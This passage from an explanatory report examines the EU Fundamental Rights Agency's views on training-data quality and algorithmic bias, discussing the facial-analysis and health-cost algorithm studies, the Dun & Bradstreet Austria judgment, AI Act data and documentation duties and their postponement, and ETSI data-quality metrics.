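Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have explained part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were consistent in quality and included many people of both skin types. They found much the same pattern. The disparity is thus well established for these programs as they were in 2017, but its cause is less certain. Unbalanced training data is a plausible explanation, since two public collections of faces that the researchers examined were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned. However, the three companies did not disclose what data they had used, and the thresholds they chose for classifying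 faces as "male" or "female" also affect each group's errors.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published four months after FRA's paper, provided a stronger test. The researchers had access to the predictions, data and objective of a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program did not use race as a feature. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, on the assumption that patients with high costs are the ones who need help.

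The algorithm treated Black and white patients alike when predicting costs, but it was badly biased as a measure of health. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers linked to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

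Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The developers needed to choose a different target. Collecting data on more patients or correcting their bills would not have produced this change, because the bills were accurate and the hospital already had the information on illness.

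Their result counts against the claim that biased AI is mainly a matter of bad data, but it fits FRA's framework well. Using costs to measure health is the same mistake as using punctuality to measure how good an employee is. Measurement error depends on the data and on the purpose they are used for, which developers choose. FRA's word "mainly" obscures this, and a company may look for a cleaner dataset as a result when it should be asking what it wants to predict.

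Other causes of wrong or unfair results fall outside the framework. FRA's later policing simulations went wrong even when they started from accurate records, and in its 2019 paper FRA called for scrutiny of how an algorithm works as well as of its data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names datasets as one of three broad challenges in reducing AI bias, alongside testing and human factors. This describes the problem better than FRA's list of cases does, although inspecting the data is still a sensible place to start.

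### From supervised learning to language models

Most of FRA's examples involve predicting one outcome for an identifiable population. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The next word serves as the label, so nobody has to label this text by hand. Measurement error is still possible, because how often people write something is a poor measure of whether it is true or fair. Developers usually then train the model on people's judgements of its answers, which brings back the problems of human labelling.

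Representation error now depends more on who posts online than on who has internet access. Eurostat found that in 2025, 94% of people in the EU had recently used the internet, but only 16% had expressed opinions on civic or political issues online. A model trained on such posts to learn how Europeans talk about politics would therefore draw on about one person in six. Meng's warning about size applies here too, at least in spirit, because more posts from the same sixth would not show what the others think.

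Deciding whether data are fit for purpose is harder when a model has thousands of purposes. The same model may draft letters in Vienna and sort job applications in Sofia, and its developer cannot check the training data against every group of people it will affect. Much of the checking therefore falls to the organisations that use the model. The employer in Sofia would need to test it on Bulgarian applications, for the same reason that Loomis wanted a test on people in Wisconsin.

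## What did FRA want disclosed and documented, and has it happened?

The employer in Sofia can test a model on Bulgarian applications, but if the model does badly, the employer may not be able to tell why without knowing what data the developer used. FRA wanted the people who build and use algorithms to record this information and share it with those who have to check or challenge a decision.

### Recommendations and dataset descriptions

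In 2018 FRA made four short recommendations, on data quality, openness, impact assessment and expert oversight. It wanted organisations to be open about data, code and logic, and to explain how they were using an algorithm, partly so that people could challenge decisions. An impact assessment would examine whether a system might discriminate on protected grounds and how proxies could bias its results. Oversight would involve statisticians, lawyers, social scientists, computer scientists, mathematicians and experts in the subject. In the loan example, a statistician could show that the postcode was a proxy for group membership, but a lawyer would have to judge whether the lender could justify using it.

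In 2019 FRA suggested more specifically that organisations write descriptions of their datasets. Computer scientists had recently proposed "datasheets" and "nutrition labels" for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components, which engineers use to check the components against industry standards. A datasheet for data about people would record how the dataset was created, what it contains, and how the data were collected, processed and distributed.

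Social scientists already had documentation similar to what FRA wanted. FRA praised European data archives, which describe their holdings so that other researchers can reuse them. Many archives follow the Data Documentation Initiative, an international standard for describing data from surveys and other sources. These descriptions include the population covered, the collection method (such as interviews or online tracking), the sampling procedure, and the period and area.

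FRA also recommended the European Statistics Code of Practice, which Eurostat and the national statistical offices follow, as a reference for AI. The code covers how an organisation works as well as the data it produces. Offices publish their quality policy, monitor how they produce data, measure and document errors, report on quality regularly and, where appropriate, have outside experts review the results. For a system used for years, these practices would be more useful than a datasheet that nobody updates.

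### Five questions about a job-finding system

The 2019 paper ends with five groups of questions, which FRA offered as a minimum. One of the paper's examples, a system that predicts when an unemployed person will find work, shows what they involve. The features are people's demographic characteristics and employment history, and the label is whether they found a job after some time. An employment office could build such a system from its own files.

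FRA would want the office to ask where its data come from and who is responsible for collecting, maintaining and sharing them. The office's data come from caseworkers, who notice when someone stops reporting but do not always learn why. Of 1,000 people who registered, say, 500 are recorded as having found work within six months, 200 are still looking and 300 have stopped reporting. If the office counts those 300 as jobless, its system will learn from data showing a 50% success rate. If 200 of them found jobs without telling the office, the true rate is 70%.

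The office should also ask what information the data include and whether it suits the purpose. A label that counts any job makes no distinction between a week of harvest work and a permanent post. If the office wants to offer training courses to the people who would benefit most, it needs more than a forecast of who will find work, because someone with poor prospects might gain a great deal from a course or nothing at all.

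FRA also asked who the data cover and who is under-represented. Parents returning to work may not register if they are not entitled to benefits, so the files will contain few of them. FRA asked separately about gaps in the records of people who are included. If an immigrant's jobs abroad are missing, the system may treat an experienced nurse as someone who has never worked. Finally, the office should check what period and area the data cover. Files from a city during a boom would make the system overestimate job prospects in a town whose main factory has just closed.

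FRA's five questions have no pass mark. For example, FRA set no limit on missing records. It also did not ask here how often the system is wrong about each group. But an official with no technical training could put all five questions to a supplier. The question about purpose would also have been useful to the developers of the American health program that used costs to measure illness.

### Is there a legal right to know about training data?

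FRA argued that existing law supported disclosure. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees the right to an effective remedy, and FRA applied it to any refusal based on an algorithm's output, whether or not the decision was automated. FRA said that to use this right, people need information on how the algorithm works. They also need accessible information on the quality of the training data, because assessing an algorithm includes assessing its data.

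For public authorities, FRA also relied on the principle of good administration. Article 41 of the Charter, which applies to the EU's own institutions, includes a duty to give reasons for decisions. FRA noted that established EU law extends the principle to national administrations. A score alone does little to explain a decision. FRA suggested that the duty "can also be interpreted" as requiring authorities to reveal which data sources they used to train a system, but it cited no judgment that had read the duty this way.

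FRA found the GDPR's accuracy principle too narrow because it focuses on facts about individuals. A lender can reject someone because of statistics about their postcode and occupation even if every fact it holds about them is correct. Training data may also be anonymous, and the GDPR does not cover anonymous data.

FRA therefore turned to another rule, which requires that people subject to automated decisions receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". A system that learns from examples gets its logic from those examples, so FRA considered a description and assessment of the training data "an essential component" of this information.

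### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the same phrase. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The company later told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

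A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what more the company had to disclose to CK. The expert thought that CK should receive at least the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should add a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

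The Court of Justice instead focused on whether CK could understand the answer. It ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also said that CK could use her right of access to see the credit profile itself. That partly settles the debate FRA noted in 2019 about inferred labels, at least for scores of this kind.

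The judgment supports FRA's general argument, because the Court also reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision they do not understand. The Court did not discuss training data, so the judgment does not confirm FRA's claim about it. The Vienna court had asked whether CK should be told where the input variables came from, but the Court of Justice did not answer that question separately.

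The kind of explanation the Court suggested could leave out the training data. The lender in the earlier example might tell an applicant from postcode X that she would have got the loan if she had lived in Y. She would learn that her postcode mattered, but not that the system had copied the decisions of prejudiced loan officers. A later court could still require more, because the Court read the GDPR as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. FRA's reading is a sensible extension of the law, but the Court has not adopted it.

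The GDPR right is also narrower than the one FRA derived from the Charter. It is clearest for decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If an official considers a score before deciding, the person may need another legal basis for getting an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision. It will be of little use before December 2027, when the rules on which of these systems count as high-risk begin to apply.

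### Trade secrets and copyright

FRA conceded that copyright, intellectual property and business secrets could make transparency difficult. This concern has some merit, because if a credit-scoring company had to publish its exact formula, competitors could copy it and applicants could learn to manipulate their scores.

In CK's case, the Court held that a company invoking a trade secret cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. An intelligible explanation does not normally require the full formula, so the conflict between access and secrecy should often be smaller than companies suggest.

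Describing a dataset avoids much of the problem because a company can do it without releasing any records. It could state, for example, that it trained its system on Austrian repayment records from 2015 to 2018, with few borrowers under 25. FRA's 2018 call for openness about code is harder to defend, because publishing code could cost a company a good deal and the person refused a contract would probably not understand it, though an auditor might.

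Copyright need not stop developers from describing a dataset, because a description need not copy the works in it. They may stay silent because a list of their sources could help copyright holders sue them. The AI Act does not allow secrecy for this reason. One stated purpose of its public summaries of training content is to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

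Several duties in the Act resemble FRA's proposals. Most apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 10(2) requires providers to address the origin, labelling, cleaning, gaps and possible biases of their data. Providers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to "measure and represent", terms that closely match FRA's two kinds of error.

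Under Article 10(3), the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Article 10(4) also requires providers to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Loomis made this kind of complaint about software that nobody had tested on Wisconsin's population.

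Annex IV, on technical documentation, uses the word "datasheets". It requires the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how they were labelled. The similarity does not show that FRA influenced the text, since the idea of datasheets came from computer scientists.

The technical documentation goes to the authorities and to the bodies that assess whether a system complies, so an applicant refused a loan will not see it. It therefore supports official oversight more than it supports the right to a remedy, which was FRA's main argument for disclosure.

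Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring system does not have to do this assessment, although FRA's 2018 recommendation was not limited to certain types of organisation. The Act does not require experts from several disciplines to take part, but a recital suggests that organisations could consult independent experts and representatives of the people affected.

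As of December 2026, none of these duties for high-risk systems applied. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance, Article 10(2)–(4) | Mainly the authorities, through the technical documentation | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
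| Technical documentation, Annex IV | Authorities and assessment bodies | The same dates |
| Impact assessment, Article 27 | The authority that supervises the market | 2 December 2027 |
| Summary of training content, Article 53 | The public | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before the new dates has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. For example, if a provider first sold a hiring system in November 2027 and kept the design the same, it could still sell that system to a company in 2029 without meeting Article 10.

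The Omnibus did not change the substance of Article 10(2) to (4). It allows companies with fewer than 750 employees, within certain financial limits, to use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Organisations carrying out an impact assessment may also reuse relevant parts of the one they did under data-protection law. Reusing them saves work, but FRA warned in 2019 that assessments needed to go beyond data protection.

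The duty already in force is to publish a summary, and it applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They follow a template from the Commission and describe their main data sources, including large public datasets and the web domains from which they scraped the most data. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology news site. The summary mostly answers FRA's question about where data come from, but a list of domains does not show how many of the writers were over 70 or which countries they lived in.

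### What organisations know and disclose

FRA's *Getting the future right* (2020) drew on about 100 interviews. In the study's press release, *Now is the time to ensure artificial intelligence works for Europeans* (2020), FRA reported confusion about how AI affects people's rights, even among organisations that already used it. An organisation unsure of those effects would struggle to say whether its data were fit for purpose.

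FRA returned to the subject in December 2025 with a report on high-risk AI. It interviewed providers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and also held focus groups and interviews with people whose rights AI might affect. Five years after the earlier study, FRA still saw a need for basic guidance. It recommended guiding organisations in the use of impact assessments and providing "an evidence base" for assessing and mitigating risks (FRA, 2025). Only the Netherlands and Spain appear in both studies, and interviews with selected organisations cannot show what share of European companies document their data.

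The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers of the largest AI models out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the edition published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies, so the drop does not measure a change in the same firms' behaviour. IBM's score suggests that extensive disclosure is possible despite commercial pressure.

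A high score would not prove that the data were good, and somebody would still have to read the documents and be able to act on them. Micheli et al., in a 2023 article on AI documentation, likewise accept that transparency in the abstract does not guarantee reliability or accountability, though they see established documentation practices as useful.

### Are there agreed standards now?

In 2019 FRA wrote that there were "no agreed standards for data quality assessments for machine learning applications". That is no longer true. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259. In May 2026 the European standards body ETSI published *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics*, which defines 18 metrics with formulas, including completeness, timeliness, label quality, measurement bias and representation bias.

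The last two names sound like FRA's two kinds of error. ETSI calculates measurement bias as the average difference between the recorded values and the true ones. In its example, air-quality sensors read 0.62 micrograms per cubic metre too low on average. This works when a better instrument can supply the true values, which none can do for a quality like being a "good employee". ETSI notes that accuracy is often impossible to calculate for data about people, because nobody has the true values.

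ETSI's report uses "representation bias" differently from FRA's "representation error", as a metric that divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. ETSI tried it on 32,561 records from an American census dataset, in which 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men had high incomes. The ratio was 0.36, far below the 0.8 threshold often used as a warning sign. But if men really earned more, the ratio would be low even in a dataset that recorded everyone's income correctly and covered the population perfectly.

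ETSI's "coverage" metric is closer to what FRA meant, but in this test it measured only whether each of five racial categories appeared in the data. All five did, so the dataset scored 100%. It would have scored the same if four of the categories had contained only one person each. Women made up only 33% of the records, which neither score reflects. An organisation could report both scores without answering FRA's question about who is under-represented.

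In its report, ETSI concluded that quality depends on the intended use and that many metrics need information from outside the dataset, such as documentation of its origin. FRA had argued much the same in 2019. The report is not yet a binding specification, though ETSI recommends developing one from it. Providers are still waiting for the harmonised standards that would give them a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and the delay to those standards was one reason for postponing Article 10.
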